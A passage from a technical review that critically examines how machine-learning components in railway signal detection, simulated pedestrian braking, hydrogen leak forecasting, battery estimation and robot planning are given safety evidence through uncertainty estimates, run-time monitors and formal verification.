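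Even the second guarantee can hold when the detector has missed a signal. An enlarged box around one signal can also cover a neighbour that the detector missed, and the neighbour then counts as located. The next step in the chain receives a large area containing two signals and has to determine which one applies to the train.

The experiments were reasonably consistent with the coverage theorem. Most results for the second guarantee came within a percentage point of the 10 per cent target. The retrained DETR reached 12 per cent, a difference that chance could explain with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images. The selection of images is a weaker point. Andéol and colleagues took 3,414 images from 41 online videos and chose them by running an existing detector on the footage. A signal that the detector missed could enter the dataset only if the detector had responded to something else in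 the same image, so the hardest signals are probably under-represented. The group also appears to have split the dataset by image into calibration and test sets, which would put the same railway lines in both. In an earlier paper on the task, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), the group called its dataset exploratory.

An error rate of 10 per cent is also far too high for any safety integrity level. Suppose a train passes 30 signals an hour and each signal outside the boxes counts as a dangerous failure. That makes three failures an hour, which is 300,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. This calculation overstates the risk, because the camera sees each signal in many images and the driver is also watching, but adjusting for these factors does not close the gap. Andéol and colleagues think it unlikely that conformal prediction alone can bring the risk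 low enough.

Many railway functions need much more than SIL 1. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom, reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and speed control are at SIL 4, and door management is at SIL 3. The paper equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is near the strict end of the band; the band's upper limit allows one in about 11,400 years. It also reports that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, and it contains no trial that suggests otherwise.

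### Braking for pedestrians in a simulator

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and they warn against using the system in a real vehicle. They restricted the operating domain as much as possible, to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

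The system decides in stages:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes.

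The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses the image to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it from them. It is trained to reconstruct familiar images accurately, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those it was trained on. SMIRK rejects an image if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004.

SMIRK refrains from braking when its monitor rejects an image, whereas the factory machine stops. The check therefore reduces needless braking but can only increase the number of missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues explain that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but cannot counteract sudden braking on an empty road. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver. In a driverless car, nobody could brake if the check wrongly kept SMIRK from doing so.

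The results on the developers' own test images show both effects. The results and limit for false detections apply within 80 metres, and those for missed pedestrians apply within 50 metres.

| | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.012 |
| Pedestrians missed, as a share of images | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |

SMIRK meets its limit on false detections only with the check, so the safety case relies on an estimate of how unfamiliar an input is. The check reduced false detections by 431 but increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian by 20. It could do more harm in use, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly from then on. Rejecting one image of a pedestrian can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

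The limits are less demanding than they look. Borg and colleagues adapted them from earlier research on pedestrian detection rather than deriving them from a permitted failure rate. The system also did worse than its average when the pedestrian was only partly in view at the edge of the picture. With the check, it missed the pedestrian in 185 of these 778 images (24 per cent). These were most of the 212 misses in the whole test. People stepping into the road from the side first appear this way, though the system may still detect them in time in later images of the same approach.

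Engineers from Infotiv, a company in the same project, repeated the test on separate data. They had not helped develop the network, so this was the most independent check in any of the five applications, though it was not an outside assessment. The autoencoder reduced the rate of false detections from 0.21 to 0.015 per 100 images.

The 208,884 images in that test show only three simulated people and two geometric shapes, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The autoencoder was meant to reject objects such as cones and cubes. Across both tests, the system rejected all four kinds of shape that the developers had kept out of training. If each kind counts as one independent case, the system could still accept up to 53 per cent of new kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. Real roads contain dogs, bins and plastic bags, which differ from one another more than a cone differs from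 a pyramid. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated non-pedestrians among their main lessons.

The tests of the complete system used 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it provides weak statistical evidence, because even 25 runs without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 11 per cent.

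The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence, from data requirements to test logs. Borg and colleagues found that even their tiny operating domain needed a large safety case. They evaluated it in workshops and through the journal's peer review. Reviewers can judge whether a safety case is coherent, but they don't normally rerun its tests or decide whether a product is allowed on the road.

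### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

The hydrogen system uses better-developed uncertainty estimates but relies on them less. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* places it at usage level D. The conventional shutdown system beside it acts when hydrogen reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4 per cent in air. The paper states that this shutdown system meets the required integrity level by itself, but does not name the level. The AI is meant to warn operators earlier, so that they can increase ventilation or slow the refuelling of a ship and avoid a costly shutdown.

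During the first ten seconds of a leak, an ensemble of seven small networks estimates how much gas is escaping. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an interval with each prediction, then uses that estimate to forecast the gas concentration at any point in the room. Operators see the forecast with its interval, and a large spread among the seven networks' estimates can trigger a separate warning.

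The data came from 22 experiments and ten computer simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. The authors held back four experiments to test the Gaussian process.

| Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 percentage points |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 percentage points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 percentage points |

According to the paper, intervals that contain the true value more often than their stated rate are acceptable for safety, and its own intervals are still narrow enough to be informative. The first claim is fair, but the second is doubtful. The main question is whether hydrogen will pass 4 per cent, and the average 95 per cent interval is more than three times as wide as that limit. A forecast of 10 per cent might come with a range from about 4 to 16 per cent. The paper reports average errors and coverage, but not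 how often the system would have warned operators in time or raised false alarms, which operators would need to know.

The intervals also leave out error in the estimated leak rate. The Gaussian process treats the estimate as exact, and the coverage test appears to have used the true rate. Using the estimated rate raises the average error in concentration from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points. The networks have little training data on large leaks and severely underestimate those above one gram per second. The forecast is therefore too low for the most dangerous leaks, and its interval doesn't account for this error.

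This weakness would be unacceptable in a safety function, but at level D the shutdown system still acts on the sensor readings, regardless of the forecast. The design includes an input guard and a run-time monitor that could catch some bad forecasts, but nobody has built them yet. The level D classification is the authors' own reading of ISO/IEC TR 5469, and they describe the whole system as a proof of concept.

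### Conventional checks for a battery and a robot

If an electric car underestimates how full its battery is during charging, it may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a neural network that makes this estimate from voltage, current and temperature. They added a monitor that contains no AI and blocks the estimate when voltage and temperature indicate danger.

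The monitor also lets developers split the work between two standards, applying ISO 26262 to the monitor in the usual way and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. Unless the monitor can catch every dangerous failure of the network, the network still needs safety requirements of its own. Skoglund and colleagues say that their monitor handles some of these failures, so their network keeps some safety requirements. They don't use an uncertainty estimate.

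Their experiment tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. They fixed one bit at a time at 0 or 1 in the 64-bit inputs and compared the network's estimates with those from the unaltered inputs. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. In the tests with bits fixed at 0, temperature faults changed the data most but the estimates least, so an engineer can't judge a sensor fault's effect only by how much it changes the data.

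Some of the worst faults would be easy to catch. The network expects inputs between 0 and 1. If a certain bit is stuck at 1, an input of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which one line of conventional code can detect as out of range. A high bit stuck at 0 can turn the same input into almost exactly 0, which is still in range, so detecting that fault requires a comparison with other sensors or earlier readings.

The experiment supports checking inputs but does not yet show that this monitor is effective, which Skoglund and colleagues leave to future work. If the monitor reads the same voltage sensor as the network, a stuck sensor can cause errors in both. The data also cover only battery discharging, while the most serious hazard arises during charging. The paper sets out what an independent assessor should look at, but no assessor has used this guidance on a finished system.

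The robot project comes closer to testing the checks themselves. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes work for the technology group Hitachi from August 2024 to March 2025. A simulated robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a person reached into the same space in various ways. The robot had learned its movements by trial and error, which does not guarantee safe behaviour. Fraunhofer IKS listed the risks of such a planner and added run-time checks against them, following the architectures in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

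In 10,000 simulated scenarios, every check made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The checks sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished the task safely, but Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable. Its summary gives no rates and no SIL, so readers can't tell how much safer the robot became. Even if none of the 10,000 scenarios had ended in a collision, the test could show only that the failure rate was at most 0.0003 per scenario. At ten such encounters an hour, that is 300 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

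The result suggests that different checks catch different failures, at least in this simulator. To reproduce it, a designer would have to measure each check on the failures that the others miss.

### What a proof about a network covers

All of these results come from samples. Formal verification instead proves a statement about every input in a stated range, and it works best for small networks with few inputs. Suppose a learned controller sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance d to the nearest person, in metres:

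speed = 0.5 × max(0, d − 1) − 0.5 × max(0, d − 3)

The designers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 when a person is within 2 metres. Up to a distance of 1 metre, both terms are zero and the robot stands still. Between 1 and 2 metres, the speed at distance d is 0.5 × (d − 1), which is at most 0.5. The speed therefore stays within the limit at every distance up to 2 metres, including distances that nobody tested.

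Each "max" has two cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The example has four combinations, while a network with 300 "max" operations can have about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but the work still grows quickly with network size.

Besides size, another obstacle is stating the requirement. The designers could state theirs because the input was a distance. The camera's designers would have to describe, in pixels, every image that contains a person, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need a network. The proof also doesn't cover the sensor. If the sensor reports 3 metres when the person is 1.5 metres away, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the speed the formula gives for 3 metres.

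For images, researchers usually prove something weaker. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* recommends robustness certificates, which guarantee that small changes to an image x can't change the network's answer f(x):

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < c

One way to obtain the radius c is to train the network so that the difference between its two scores can't change faster than a known rate K. If the score for "clear" exceeds the score for "person" by g, then c = g / K. With g = 4 and K = 1, the certificate covers every change of length less than 4. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, making every pixel brighter by 0.04 is a change of length 4. The certificate therefore covers a slight change in the light but not fog or dusk.

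The paper suggests triggering a fallback when the radius is too small, which would turn the certificate into a kind of uncertainty estimate. Unlike an ensemble's spread, this estimate has a proven meaning, but a large radius shows only that the network's answer is stable, and a safety function needs evidence that the answer is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a worker in a hooded coat for background, its answer of "clear" may well have a large radius.
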